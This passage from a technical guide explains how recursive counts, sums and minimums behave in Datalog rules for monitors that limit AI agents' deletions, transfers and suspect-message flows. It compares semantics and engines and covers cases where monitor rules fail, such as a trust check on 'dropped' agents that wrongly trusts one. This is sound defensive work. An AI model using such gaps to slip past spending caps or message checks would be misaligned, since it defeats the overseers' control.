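              suspect(a), suspect(b).
```

This is ordinary recursion and reaches the same fixpoint, but it gets longer as the threshold rises, like the earlier rule that listed three deletions.

### Which tests stay true as facts arrive

Some tests stay true whenever the set shrinks. Pelov, Denecker and Bruynooghe call these anti-monotone in *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates*. They prove that if an aggregate's value never falls as the set grows, then "at least" and "more than" are monotone tests of it, while "at most" and "less than" are anti-monotone. For "at least", this follows because if the value is at least *d* on one set, it is no lower on any larger set containing that one, so it is still at least *d*.

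The examples below use the running trace, with its three deletions and five completed transfers.

| Test | Effect of adding facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| count at least *k* | stays true | "at least 2 deletions" holds from minute 59 on |
| sum at least *c*, no negative amounts | stays true | "at least $800" holds from minute 61 on |
| sum at least *c*, with refunds | can become false | a $300 refund after minute 62 lowers $1,000 to $700 |
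| maximum at least *c* | stays true | "a transfer of $300 or more" holds from minute 58 on |
| minimum at most *c* | stays true | "a transfer of $100 or less" holds from minute 0 on |
| count exactly *k* | can become true, then false | "exactly 2 deletions" holds only from minute 59 to 63 |
| count at most *k* | can only become false | "at most 2 deletions" fails at minute 63 |
| average at least *c* | can change either way | "at least $200" holds from minute 61, but another $100 transfer would make it false |

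Negative amounts are the easiest of these problems to overlook, because the rule looks the same with or without them. *Rewriting recursive aggregates in answer set programming* (2015) treats sums with negative weights as potentially non-monotone. One remedy is to replace every negative weight with zero, as the `#sum+` aggregate does in *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (2021). After the $300 refund, `#sum+` would still return $1,000, so it can enforce a cap on gross spending but not on net spending.

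The threshold has to stay fixed too. Once true, "at least *k*" stays true as the count rises, but it can become false if *k* rises. If the rules also raised the threshold for each new suspect message, an earlier conclusion could lose its support. A threshold that comes from a recorded fact is safe.

The set must also only grow. FORGE's cap on unscanned edits compares a sum of positive sizes with a threshold, but the sum falls after a passing scan because the rule for unscanned edits uses negation. The table applies only to tests on facts that the same recursion is still deriving. Once a lower layer is complete, a rule above it can use any of these tests on that layer's facts, including "exactly" and "at most".

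### Permanent breaches and provisional permission

A breach of a whole-run limit is permanent if the amounts can't be negative. Once completed transfers exceed $600, no later transfer can bring the total back to $600 or less. An engine can therefore derive the breach from whatever part of the record it has and keep the conclusion. It can't do the same with permission, because a total that is at most $600 on the facts so far may exceed $600 when the next fact is added.

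Suppose a monitor gathers its record from several machines and has received only the facts about t4, t5 and t6. The amounts in those facts total $800, so the run has broken a $600 cap, whatever the missing facts contain. If the monitor has received only the facts about t1, t2 and t4, the total is $500, and it can't declare the run within its cap until it knows that no facts are missing.

*Monotonic Properties of Completed Aggregates in Recursive Queries* (2019) builds this difference into the definition of a sum. A running sum grows monotonically as the engine reads the set. A final rule marks the sum as complete once the running count equals the size of the set. This rule is not monotone, because a new member would make the set larger.

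The rules for a limit should therefore derive `deny` from a breach, and derive `allow` only in a later step, once all denials are known. This form suits FORGE and Dogwood because a denial overrides any permission in both. A rule that derives `allow` from "at most" is safe only when the set it aggregates is already complete. A monitor can ensure this by freezing the record when it decides a call.

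Because an exceeded limit stays exceeded, a run can also get stuck. After three delete requests under a limit of two, the monitor will deny every further deletion until someone raises the limit or starts a new trace. In the same way, one mistaken $5,000 request can block all later payments if the cap counts attempted payments. Capping the sum of completed transfers and the proposed one avoids this, because a denied transfer is never recorded as completed. With refunds or time windows, the total can fall, so an exceeded limit no longer has to stay exceeded.

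### Company control

In the rule for suspect messages, the recursion passes on only a yes or no. Sometimes the rules also need to store the total while it is still changing. Ross and Sagiv worked out what such rules mean in *Monotonic aggregation in deductive databases* (1992; journal version 1997).

One of their main examples is about companies. Company *x* controls company *y* if *x*, together with the companies that *x* controls, owns more than half of *y*. In the notation used so far, with shares in percent, their rules are:

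```
held(x, x, y, n) :- owns(x, y, n).
held(x, z, y, n) :- controls(x, z), owns(z, y, n).

stake(x, y, s) :- held(x, _, y, _),
                  s = sum n : { held(x, _, y, n) }.

controls(x, y) :- stake(x, y, s), s > 50.
```

The second column of `held` names the company that owns the shares. It distinguishes equal holdings the same way the call ID distinguishes equal transfers.

*Grounding Recursive Aggregates* (Gebser, Kaminski and Schaub, 2016) uses an example with four companies. Company c1 owns 60% of c2 and 20% of c3, c2 owns 35% of c3, and c3 owns 51% of c4. If each pass runs the four rules in order, c1's stakes change as follows.

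| Pass | Stake in c2 | Stake in c3 | Stake in c4 | Companies c1 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | none | c2 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% + 35% = 55% | none | c2, c3 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 51% | c2, c3, c4 |
| 4 | 60% | 55% | 51% | no change |

Company c1 controls c4 without directly owning any of its shares. An author can't move the sum to a higher layer here, because whether c2's 35% counts toward c1's stake depends on an earlier result of the same sum.

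A monitor could apply rules of this form to text. If it recorded what share of each message came from each source, it could mark a message as suspect when more than half of its text came from suspect messages.

In the second pass, `stake("c1", "c3", 55)` replaces `stake("c1", "c3", 20)`. The rule for `stake` is not monotone under the usual definition, because adding a `held` fact invalidates the old stake. These rules therefore fall outside an earlier and narrower definition of monotone programs by Mumick, Pirahesh and Ramakrishnan. They meet that definition if the programmer merges the last two rules, so that the sum appears only in the test `s > 50` and is never stored. Merging doesn't work when the aggregate value is part of the answer, as in a program for shortest paths. Ross and Sagiv handle both cases by changing the ordering they use to compare sets of facts.

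### When one set of facts is further along than another

Ross and Sagiv let a relation have a cost, a value from an ordered domain in its last column. The other columns act as a key, and a set of facts may hold only one cost for each key. For example, the set can't contain both a 20% and a 55% stake for c1 in c3.

They write *a* ⊑ *b* when cost *b* is at least as far along as cost *a*. The rule author chooses the direction for each relation. For stakes, a larger number is further along. For shortest paths, a smaller number is further along, because the computation improves its answer by finding shorter paths.

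The order on costs then extends to sets of facts. *J* ⊑ *J*′ holds if every fact in *J* has a counterpart in *J*′ with the same key and a cost at least as high in that order. Replacing a stake of 20% with one of 55% therefore moves the set up in the order, as adding a fact does.

The costs must form a complete lattice, which means that every set of costs, even an infinite one, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound within the domain. The non-negative numbers qualify only if the domain also includes infinity, because otherwise the set of all of them has no upper bound. If the costs form a complete lattice, so do the possible sets of facts.

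Let *I* be the facts from lower layers, which stay fixed, and let *T*(*J*) be the facts the rules yield in one step from *I* and *J*. A program is monotonic if *J* ⊑ *J*′ always implies *T*(*J*) ⊑ *T*(*J*′). This means that when the input moves further along in the order ⊑, the output either moves further along too or stays the same.

A sum is guaranteed to be monotone only if each key has one cost. Suppose two rules gave the same key costs of 3 and 2, for a sum of 5. If the second cost rose to 3, the two facts would be identical, the set would keep only one, and the sum would fall to 3.

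An engine can't test every pair of sets, so Ross and Sagiv give conditions it can check from the rules. Roughly, every aggregate over a relation in the recursion must be monotone in the chosen order, and so must the arithmetic and comparisons that use its result. The company rules meet these conditions because a sum of non-negative shares never falls as shares are added, and `s > 50` stays true as `s` rises.

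### Why there is a least model

A model is a set of facts that satisfies every rule, and the least model is one that lies below all the others in the order. Ross and Sagiv show that every monotonic program has one, using a theorem of Alfred Tarski about monotone operations on complete lattices. The argument takes four steps:

1. Call a set of facts *J* a pre-model if *T*(*J*) ⊑ *J*. Its costs may be further along than the rules require, but never less far. Let *M* be the greatest lower bound of all the pre-models, which exists because the sets of facts form a complete lattice.
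2. For any pre-model *J*, *M* ⊑ *J*. Since the program is monotonic, *T*(*M*) ⊑ *T*(*J*) ⊑ *J*. So *T*(*M*) lies below every pre-model, and therefore *T*(*M*) ⊑ *M*.
3. Applying *T* to both sides gives *T*(*T*(*M*)) ⊑ *T*(*M*), so *T*(*M*) is itself a pre-model. Since *M* lies below every pre-model, *M* ⊑ *T*(*M*).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give *T*(*M*) = *M*, so *M* is a fixpoint. Every model is also a pre-model, so *M* lies below all the other models.

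The proof needs pre-models because the greatest lower bound of several models isn't always a model. It also needs monotonicity in steps 2 and 3. Ross and Sagiv show what can happen without monotonicity, using a program with the facts `p("b")` and `q("b")`. One rule derives `p("a")` if exactly one `q` fact holds, and another derives `q("a")` if exactly one `p` fact holds. Adding either `p("a")` or `q("a")` to the original facts gives a minimal model, and neither model lies below the other.

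A stratified program for shortest paths may list longer and longer paths around a cycle and never compute the minimum. The reversed order solves this by letting `min` run inside the recursion, where the engine keeps only the shortest length found so far for each pair of nodes. Going around a cycle again can't shorten it, as long as no length is negative. A monitor could use this to find the fewest steps between an untrusted document and a payment, even if agents pass text back and forth.

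### Averages and unanimous votes

Some aggregates are monotone only when the number of inputs stays the same. Ross and Sagiv call an aggregate pseudo-monotonic if, for a fixed number of inputs, moving inputs up in their ordering never moves the result down in its ordering. Equal values count as separate inputs. The average is pseudo-monotonic. For example, raising one of three scores can't lower their average, although adding a fourth score can.

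To use such an aggregate in recursion, the rule author gives every input a default at the bottom of the order. Suppose a message depends on two sources, and the rules derive a risk score of 0.8 for one before deriving 0.2 for the other.

| Scores known | Average without a default | Average with a default of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule that marks the message when the average is at least 0.6 would do so too early without the default. The default ensures that the average only rises, and the rule never marks the message. The dependencies must come from a lower layer so that the number of sources can't change during the recursion.

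Ross and Sagiv's example is a circuit. The output of an AND gate is 1 if all its inputs are 1. If the program ignored a wire whose value it hadn't derived yet, the gate could output 1 and later have to return to 0. Giving every wire a default value of 0 prevents this, even if the circuit has loops.

A requirement that three named reviewers all approve a payment works the same way. If each reviewer starts at "not approved" and can't take an approval back, the condition stays true once it becomes true. If the rule checked only the answers received so far, a single approval would look unanimous.

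### Sums that never settle

A program can have a least model that its engine never finishes computing. This happens with the recursive spending rule from the delegation example when a worker that spends $10 and a sub-agent that spends $40 delegate to each other. The rule adds each agent's own spending to the totals of the agents directly below it.

| Round | Worker's total | Sub-agent's total |
|---|---|---|
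| 1 | $10 | $40 |
| 2 | $50 | $50 |
| 3 | $60 | $90 |
| 4 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 | $110 | $140 |

The totals grow by $50 every two rounds. No finite amounts satisfy the rule, but Ross and Sagiv's domain includes infinity, and in the least model both totals are infinite, even though the two agents have spent only $50 between them. The semantics gives the rule a definite meaning, but not the one its author intended. An engine that applied the rule round by round would never reach those totals.

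Evaluating a recursive sum can also go on forever when the sum stays small. Ross and Sagiv define an aggregate called `halfsum`, which returns half the sum of its inputs. In their program, `b` has the value 1, and the value of `a` is the `halfsum` of all the values, including its own. The value of `a` rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and keeps getting closer to 1. It is exactly 1 in the least model, but evaluation doesn't reach 1 in any finite number of rounds, so a rule that requires `a` to be 1 would never apply.

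Ross and Sagiv give conditions under which the rounds of evaluation end. If the program builds no new terms, it is enough that the set of possible costs is finite, or that costs are ordered so that none can keep advancing forever. Shortest paths with non-negative whole-number lengths meet the second condition, because such a length can decrease only finitely many times.

A spending rule can meet the first condition by treating every total above the cap as the same value, which guarantees that the engine finishes. With a $900 cap and whole dollars, the rule could store 901 for any total above $900, just as the running deletion count stopped at "three or more". The two agents' totals would reach 901 in round 37, and the engine would stop one round later. But the rule would still double count, so the engine would report that agents that had spent $50 had breached the $900 cap.

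The rules for suspect messages and company control avoid the problem in another way. They pass only yes-or-no facts, such as `controls("c1", "c2")`, back into the recursion, and the sum in the company control rule adds recorded shares, each at most once. With *n* messages, at most *n* rounds can mark a new message as suspect.

### Loops that support themselves

Other researchers gave recursive aggregates a more cautious meaning. In 1991, David Kemp and Peter Stuckey proposed that a rule apply an aggregate only when every fact that might belong to its set is known to be true or false. Otherwise the result is "undefined", a third truth value. Their proposal extends the well-founded semantics, an established way to interpret recursive rules with negation. In 1992, Allen Van Gelder published a different extension that leaves fewer facts undefined.

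Ross and Sagiv compare the approaches on a case based on one of Van Gelder's. Company a owns 30% of b and 30% of c, while b owns 60% of c and c owns 60% of b. If a controlled b, b's shares would bring a's stake in c to 90%, so a would control c, and c's shares would then bring a's stake in b to 90%. The two conclusions are supported only by each other, so in the least model a controls neither company. Van Gelder's semantics leaves it undefined whether a controls either one.

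They reply to Kemp and Stuckey that a monotonic program doesn't have to wait for complete sets, because an aggregate over the facts derived so far gives an approximation, and later approximations only move further in the same direction. They also prove that if a monotonic program uses negation only on lower layers and has no default values, its least model agrees with Kemp and Stuckey's semantics wherever that semantics gives true or false. The two differ only in the cases Kemp and Stuckey leave undefined, which the least model makes true or false. This is useful in a monitor, which has to allow or deny the call and would otherwise need a separate policy for "undefined".

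Kemp and Stuckey also extended the stable model semantics, under which one program may have several acceptable results. Ross and Sagiv show the weakness of this extension with a graph that has an edge of length 1 from a to b and an edge of length 0 from b to itself. The shortest path from a to b has length 1, but the program also has a stable model in which the length is 0, because a path of length 0 from a to b followed by the loop would again have length 0. Kemp and Stuckey can exclude this result by requiring the shortest path to be one of the paths. This works for `min` and `max`, whose result is one of the inputs, but not in general for a sum.

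Liu and Stoller (2020) and Pelov and colleagues later agreed with Ross and Sagiv that the least fixpoint is the correct answer for company control. In *Recursive Rules with Aggregation*, Liu and Stoller report that Kemp and Stuckey pointed out that their own version of the well-founded semantics misses expected results in this problem, and that Van Gelder acknowledged a similar gap.

The least model isn't always the intended one, though. Ross and Sagiv also describe a party where each guest will come only if enough people they know are coming. Suppose two friends will each come only if the other does. In the least model both stay home, which is right if, as Ross and Sagiv assume, each guest needs proof that the others are committed before deciding. Pelov and colleagues object that the friends could agree to go together, so the model in which both attend is also correct.

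Anyone writing rules for suspect messages has to decide whether two items should count as suspect when each is part of the evidence against the other. Such circular evidence can't arise in a trace if every message depends only on earlier ones, but it can if the rules track documents or agents, which can influence each other repeatedly. Suppose two shared files each draw on m1 and on the other file. Each has only one suspect source to begin with, so the least model leaves both clean. A rule author who finds that too lenient can lower the threshold to one.

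Unlike Ross and Sagiv's basic definition, Van Gelder's approach covers programs with recursion through both negation and aggregates. Van Gelder also objected that a system can't easily determine the right lattices automatically. *Fixpoint Semantics and Optimization of Recursive Datalog Programs with Aggregates* (Zaniolo, Yang and colleagues, 2017) traces this problem to the use of different lattices for different aggregates. Ross and Sagiv leave the choice to the program's author, who declares an order for each cost column.

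Their semantics also doesn't cover the spending limit that counts only permitted calls. Allowing one call can prevent another, so the test is anti-monotone in the facts that the rule derives, even without refunds or negative amounts. Such a limit still needs the order of the calls, or stored verdicts, to have a single result.

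## Choosing a semantics and an engine for recursive aggregates

Ross and Sagiv's semantics works only if a rule's author chooses a suitable order for every cost column. Later proposals are meant to make this easier, usually by restricting what a recursive rule can do with a number. They differ in which rules they accept and what the author has to prove. Most engines support only a small part of these proposals.

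### Counts that only grow

One proposal changes the aggregate itself. In *Extending the power of datalog recursion*, Mazuran, Serra and Zaniolo (2013) extended Datalog with conditions on the number of distinct matches. `mcount` comes from this work and returns every whole number from 1 to the size of a set. For the three deletions in the trace, it returns 1, 2 and 3. A fourth deletion would add 4 and remove nothing, so `mcount` is monotone in the ordinary sense, and a rule author can use it in recursion without choosing an order.

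It suits "at least" tests, such as the threshold of two suspect sources, but it can give wrong answers for "at most" tests. The condition `n <= 2` holds for any nonempty set, because 1 is always among the results, so a permission limited by that condition would never run out.

`msum` does the same for sums of positive numbers by counting a $100 transfer as 100 separate units. For the completed transfers, it would return every number from 1 to 1,000. Zaniolo and colleagues consider this too wasteful for a real language, so they use `msum` only to justify the ordinary `sum`, which is the largest number `msum` returns. The justification depends on whether an engine can safely take that maximum inside the recursion. They call the condition for this PreM, short for pre-mappability.

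### What PreM allows an engine to discard

Suppose a monitor needs the lowest cost at which an agent can finish a job, so that it can stop jobs the budget can't cover. Each step leads from one state of the job to another and has a price in dollars:

```
step("start", "draft", 4).
step("start", "data", 1).
step("data", "draft", 2).
step("draft", "data", 1).
step("draft", "sent", 5).

cost(y, d)     :- step("start", y, d).
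cost(y, d + e) :- cost(x, d), step(x, y, e).

cheapest(y, m) :- cost(y, _), m = min d : { cost(y, d) }.
```

Like the stratified shortest-path program described earlier, this one never finishes if there is a cycle. The agent can go back from the draft to the data any number of times, so the draft can cost $3, $4, $6, $7, $9 and so on.

If the engine keeps only the lowest cost it has found for each state, it soon stops:

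| Round | Data | Draft | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $4 | none |
| 2 | $1 | $3 | $9 |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $8 |
| 4 | $1 | $3 | $8 |

PreM states when this shortcut is correct. Let *T*(*I*) be the facts that the recursive rules yield in one step from a set of facts *I*, and let γ keep only the lowest cost for each state. Then γ is PreM if, for every *I*,

γ(*T*(*I*)) = γ(*T*(γ(*I*))).

In other words, discarding the higher costs before a step makes no difference if the engine discards them after the step anyway. Take the set in which the draft costs both $3 and $4. The next step gives costs of $8 and $9 for sending it, with a minimum of $8. Discarding the $4 first also gives $8. Zaniolo and colleagues prove that if γ is PreM and the rounds end, discarding the higher costs in each round gives the same result as taking the minimum of all the costs at the end.

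For `min`, it is enough that lowering a cost in a rule's conditions never raises the cost in its conclusion. Adding the price of a step passes this test. Now suppose a courier will send the draft for $1, but only for jobs on which the agent has already spent at least $4:

```
cost("sent", d + 1) :- cost("draft", d), d >= 4.
```

Sending can cost $5 when both draft costs are in the set, but at least $8 if the engine has discarded the $4 draft. PreM therefore fails, and the engine's answer may depend on which draft cost it found first.

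A budget limit can break PreM too. An author can safely drop every plan above $10 while taking the minimum, as long as no step has a negative price. With refunds, a plan that reaches $11 might later fall to $8, but the engine would already have dropped it. Taking the maximum under an upper limit fails even without refunds, because the highest cost so far may leave too little budget for the next step when a lower cost would leave enough. *Scaling-Up Reasoning and Advanced Analytics on BigData* (Condie, Das and colleagues, 2018) replaces any cost above the limit with the limit itself, much like storing 901 for every total above $900. This restores PreM for `max` and guarantees that the rounds end.

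Putting `min` inside the recursion can make a program much faster. Zaniolo and colleagues timed four shortest-path programs on their system DeALS. On graphs without cycles, the version that took the minimum at the end was 7 to 177 times slower than the next slowest version. On graphs with cycles, it ran out of memory on a 256 GB machine. An XY-stratified program, which moves step by step like the ledger of permitted transfers, finished but took two to three times as long as the version with `min` inside the recursion.

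The same condition lets a recursive rule use `count` instead of `mcount`. "At least 2" holds for some running count exactly when it holds for the largest one, so the engine can keep only the largest. For `sum`, the author also has to ensure that every amount is positive. A rule that passes these checks can still compute a sum the author didn't intend. The recursive spending rule from the delegation example would pass them and charge the planner $100 for $60 of work.

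For cases where a compiler can't establish PreM from the rules, Zaniolo and colleagues offer a "trust-but-verify" mode that looks for violations while the program runs. *A Case for Stale Synchronous Distributed Model for Declarative Recursive Computation* (2019) describes the check, which compares the two sides of the PreM equation in every round. Zaniolo and colleagues think a user can turn the check off after enough testing. That is reasonable for analyzing a company's own data but risky for a monitor, because an attacker can try to produce values that no test run contained.

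If a lower layer can compute how many values a set will contain, the engine can wait until that many values have arrived and then use the final sum or average, without a running count or PreM. *Monotonic Properties of Completed Aggregates in Recursive Queries* applies this to a model of people moving between cities. Each year's population is a sum over the previous year's, but the number of values to add is the same every year, so the program can compute it in advance.

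### Bounds in place of exact numbers

PreM doesn't guarantee that the rounds end. An author who wants an answer in every case can use limit Datalog, in which every derived relation with a numeric column holds only lower or upper bounds (Kaminski, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, *Stratified Negation in Limit Datalog Programs*, 2018). For example, `cost("draft", 3)` means that the agent can reach the draft for $3 or less. This implies `cost("draft", 4)` and every higher value, so the engine only has to store the 3.

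A rule in a higher layer can find the exact cost by using negation to select the value that holds when the next lower one doesn't. It can then identify the steps that belong to a cheapest plan, which the minimum cost alone doesn't reveal. Limit programs can also add up a list of numbers by going through it in a fixed order, like the running total over the trace.

Datalog with integer addition is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine whether a program implies a given fact. The restriction to bounds, together with limits on multiplication, makes the problem decidable, but solving it can still be slow. For a fixed program without negation, it is coNP-complete in the size of the data, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on the hardest inputs. Stratified negation makes it harder still. Kaminski and colleagues also identify a smaller class of programs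 that always run in polynomial time, and a monitor that has to answer before each call should use only programs from that class.

### When the rounds come to an end

*Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (Abo Khamis, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) places requirements on the values instead of the rules. It gives each fact a value from a semiring, which is a set with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, that behave much like addition and multiplication. The operation ⊗ combines the conditions within one derivation, and ⊕ combines different derivations of the same fact.

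The recursive rules are ordinary Datalog when ⊕ is "or" and ⊗ is "and". When ⊕ is `min` and ⊗ is +, the same rules compute the cheapest plan. If each value is a pair of the two lowest costs, they find the two cheapest plans for the draft, at $3 and $4, and for sending it, at $8 and $9.

Whether a program finishes depends on what happens when a derivation goes around a loop. For a value *u*, consider

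1 ⊕ *u* ⊕ *u*² ⊕ … ⊕ *u*ᵖ,

where *u*² means *u* ⊗ *u*, and 1 is the value that leaves others unchanged under ⊗. This expression combines going around the loop zero times, once, and so on up to *p* times. The value is *p*-stable if one more trip adds nothing. For cheapest plans, "1" is a cost of $0, and the minimum of $0 and any non-negative cost is $0. Every value is therefore 0-stable. For counting routes, ⊕ and ⊗ are ordinary addition and multiplication, and *u* = 1 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

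Abo Khamis and colleagues prove that, for semirings like these, every program finishes exactly when every value is *p*-stable for some *p*. If all values are 0-stable, the result is complete within *N* rounds, where *N* is the number of facts the program could derive. In the example, *N* is 4, one fact for each state, and the costs settled in round 3.

For larger values of *p*, their general bound on the number of rounds grew exponentially with *N*. Im, Moseley and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a polynomial bound in *Polynomial Time Convergence of the Iterative Evaluation of Datalogo Programs*. *Optimal Convergence of Iterative Methods for Datalogo* (2026) shows that shallower derivations absorb every deeper one, which proves that the program has finished. In planning, this means that a plan with a detour back to an earlier state can't beat the same plan without the detour. As *Circuits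 and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) notes, the semirings that are absorptive in this sense are exactly the 0-stable ones.

An author can check stability once for a type of value and then change the rules freely, whereas a new rule can break PreM. But relying on stability requires the rules to combine costs only through the two operations. This excludes the courier's discount, whose rule also tests the cost against a threshold.

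### Lattice values and Soufflé's subsumption

Several programming languages let authors define how to merge values. Flix has Datalog built in, Ascent embeds it in Rust, and Bloom is a language for distributed programs. In each, a relation can hold one lattice value per key, and when the rules derive a second value for that key, the language merges the two with the author's function. The author has to make sure that neither the order of merging nor repetition changes the result. Functions that the rules apply to these values also have to be monotone.

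Minimum, maximum and set union meet the requirement on merging. Addition doesn't, since merging the same $100 twice gives $200. A rule author can instead merge sets of call IDs with their amounts, and test whether the amounts total more than a cap. *Aggregates, Lattices, and Subsumption*, a page of programming notes, recommends treating any value seen during the recursion only as a lower bound on the final one, so a rule can test whether the value is at least some number but not whether it is exactly that number.

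Soufflé has no recursive aggregates, but it can delete a fact when a better one exists, a feature called subsumption. The following line can replace the rule for `cheapest` in the plan program:

```
cost(y, d1) <= cost(y, d2) :- d2 < d1.
```

Here `<=` means that the fact on the right replaces the one on the left if the condition holds, not that the two are compared. The engine then keeps the lowest cost for each state, as in the table of rounds. The author has to show that nothing else needed the deleted facts, and PreM is a suitable test.

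Sums are harder. *Aggregates, Lattices, and Subsumption* builds a sum by adding positive numbers in increasing order and keeping the largest partial total. For the amounts of the completed transfers, this method gives $600 instead of $1,000 because it counts equal amounts only once. A rule author could instead add the transfers in the order they appear in the trace, but an ordinary running total is simpler.

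### A rule that counts its own conclusion

Answer set programming accepts any aggregate in a recursive rule, and a program can have one answer set, several or none. Researchers disagree about which sets of facts qualify, even for a program with a single rule:

```
p("a") :- n = count : { p(_) }, n >= 0.
```

Every set has at least zero members, so the condition is always true. Under the semantics clingo uses, the rule amounts to stating `p("a")`, and the only answer set contains that fact.

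*Vicious Circle Principle and Logic Programs with Aggregates* (Gelfond and Zhang, 2014) gives the program no answer set. The principle, which goes back to Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell, forbids a definition from relying on a set whose members depend on that definition. The empty set of facts fails because the count is 0 and the rule then derives `p("a")`. The set containing `p("a")` fails because the counted set includes `p("a")`, so the fact would be part of its own support.

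The principle is practical because an author can apply it by asking what belongs to a set, without working out whether a particular test is monotone. It also excludes facts whose only support is themselves. The argument against it is that a condition true of every set holds regardless of the set's members, so it shouldn't matter what they are.

The disagreement also affects useful rules, such as the one with a threshold of two suspect sources. As before, m1 and m2 are flagged. File f draws on m1, m2 and file g, while g draws on m1 and f. In the least model, f is suspect because of m1 and m2, and g is then suspect because of m1 and f. But g is then in the set that the rule counts for f, and g's status depends on f's, so the least model is not an answer set under Gelfond and Zhang's semantics. Any result that leaves out f or g is not an answer set either, because the rule would derive the missing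 fact, so the program has no answer set.

If f didn't draw on g, both files would be suspect under either semantics. The extra evidence against f has therefore removed all of the program's conclusions, including that f is suspect and the verdicts on unrelated calls. For "at least" thresholds in a monitor, the least model is the better choice.

Liu and Stoller respond to such disagreements by letting rule writers declare their assumptions about each relation. They can state whether its facts may be undefined, whether the given rules are the only way to derive them, and whether facts that support only each other are false. Ross and Sagiv's two party guests would stay home under the last assumption, and their attendance would be undefined without it. Reviewers then have to understand these declarations as well as the rules.

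Logica, a language developed at Google, also allows any combination of recursion and aggregates. Skvortsov, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diamonds Are Forever* that its results can depend on the order in which the engine runs the rules, and that some programs approach a useful result without reaching a fixpoint. They define the meaning of such programs by the facts that eventually stabilize. This definition gives the usual least fixpoint for ordinary Datalog and never contradicts a definite answer of the well-founded semantics. It suits rankings and estimates better than hard caps, because a reviewer should be able to reproduce every denial under a cap.

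### What the engines accept

Few of these proposals are available in the engines that a policy author is likely to use.

| Engine | An aggregate in a recursive cycle | Alternative or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | rejects it | subsumption can replace `min` and `max` |
| Nemo | rejects it | compute the aggregate in a higher layer |
| RDFox | rejects it | compute the aggregate in a higher layer |
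| clingo | accepts it | a program may have several answer sets or none |
| FlowLog | accepts it | the author has to check that the result is meaningful |

The entries for Nemo and RDFox follow Krötzsch's 2025 lecture notes. For Soufflé, *FlowLog* (2025) confirms the restriction and explains why the feature is hard to add. Fast Datalog engines process only the new facts in each round and assume that old facts stay true. A recursive minimum breaks that assumption, because the $3 draft has to replace the $4 one. FlowLog runs on Differential Dataflow, a library that tracks changes to data, and can use that tracking to replace the old value.

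FlowLog's language overview lists `count`, `sum`, `min` and `max` but doesn't mention cycles. However, *FlowLog* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists recursive aggregation among the engine's features. The paper also describes a `fixpoint` block, which reruns its rules until nothing changes and lets marked relations shrink between rounds. Its example repeatedly removes graph points with fewer than *k* remaining neighbors.

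A monitor could use the same method to trust an agent only while it has at least two trusted partners, meaning other agents with which it exchanges vouchers. In this version, `mutual` lists each pair of partners in both directions:

```
fixpoint {
  .iterative active
  .iterative partners
  active(a, b) :- mutual(a, b), !dropped(a), !dropped(b).
  partners(a, count(b)) :- active(a, b).
  dropped(a) :- partners(a, n), n < 2.
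}
```

Unlike a least model, which starts with nobody trusted, this starts with everyone and removes those without enough support.

A monitor should trust only agents that still appear in `active`, not every agent missing from `dropped`. Suppose three agents each have a fourth agent as their only partner. The rules drop the first three, which leaves the fourth with no partners. An empty group gets no count, so the rules never derive `dropped` for the fourth agent, and a monitor that checked only `dropped` would trust it by mistake.

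### Which agent limits need any of this

Most don't. An author can go through the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does the limit count or sum only recorded events? Rate limits, spending caps and deletion limits do, and an ordinary aggregate is enough.
2. Does it depend on the monitor's own earlier decisions, like a cap on permitted transfers? The monitor can store each verdict as a fact.
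3. Can the recursion finish before the counting starts? This works for the spending of an agent and everyone it delegates to.
4. Does each item depend only on earlier ones? The monitor can then decide whether a message is suspect when it arrives, using the stored status of its sources. If a scanner flags an old message later, the monitor has to recompute the messages after it, in order.

What remains are rules about things that can influence each other in a circle, such as shared files or agents, and searches for a cheapest or shortest route. For these, the choice of engine depends on the aggregate:

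| Rule | Suitable engine | What the author has to check |
|---|---|---|
| fewest steps from an untrusted file to a payment | Soufflé with subsumption, or FlowLog | PreM |
| at least two suspect sources | Soufflé, naming two different sources | nothing beyond ordinary recursion |
| at least *k* suspect sources, with *k* in a settings file | clingo | *k* stays fixed during the evaluation |
| more than half of a file's text from suspect files | clingo, with shares as whole numbers | no share is negative |
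| enough support from other trusted agents | FlowLog with a `fixpoint` block | the rounds end, and agents with no support left are not trusted |

A team that already runs Soufflé can keep it and add a second engine for one such rule. The second engine can compute the suspect files and pass them to Soufflé as recorded facts, as long as it finishes before Soufflé evaluates the call and none of its inputs depend on Soufflé's verdict.

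## Choosing between whole-run totals and time windows

Rate limits and spending caps rarely need recursion, but the people who write them must decide how far back to count. A limit of $600 could apply to the whole run, to each hour on the clock, or to the 60 minutes before each call. For the same calls, the amount that can be spent differs among these versions.

### Four forms of limit

Let call *i* happen at time *tᵢ* with amount *aᵢ*, which is 1 if the rule only counts calls. The monitor has to decide whether to allow call *k*. For the first three forms, it adds up some of the amounts and allows the call if the total is at most the limit *N*.

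| Form | Calls in the total |
|---|---|
| Whole-run total | every *i* ≤ *k* |
| Fixed window of length *w* | every *i* ≤ *k* with ⌊*tᵢ*/*w*⌋ = ⌊*tₖ*/*w*⌋ |
| Sliding window of length *w* | every *i* ≤ *k* with *tₖ* − *tᵢ* < *w* |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". If *w* is 60 minutes, ⌊*t*/*w*⌋ is 0 for minutes 0 to 59 and 1 for minutes 60 to 119, so the count restarts every hour.

A token bucket keeps a level instead of a total. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a rate of *r* tokens per minute. If the level was *L* after the last decision, at time *t*, then at time *tₖ* it is

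*L*′ = min(*b*, *L* + *r*(*tₖ* − *t*)).

If *L*′ is at least *aₖ*, the monitor allows the call and removes *aₖ* tokens. In a spending cap, one token stands for one dollar.

### A $600 hourly cap on the trace

Suppose the run in the trace began on the hour. The agent completed transfers of $100, $100 and $300 in the first clock hour, then $300 and $200 in the second. Each clock hour totals $500, so a fixed window with a $600 cap allows all five transfers. But the last three happened within five minutes, and the sliding hour that ends at minute 62 totals $800.

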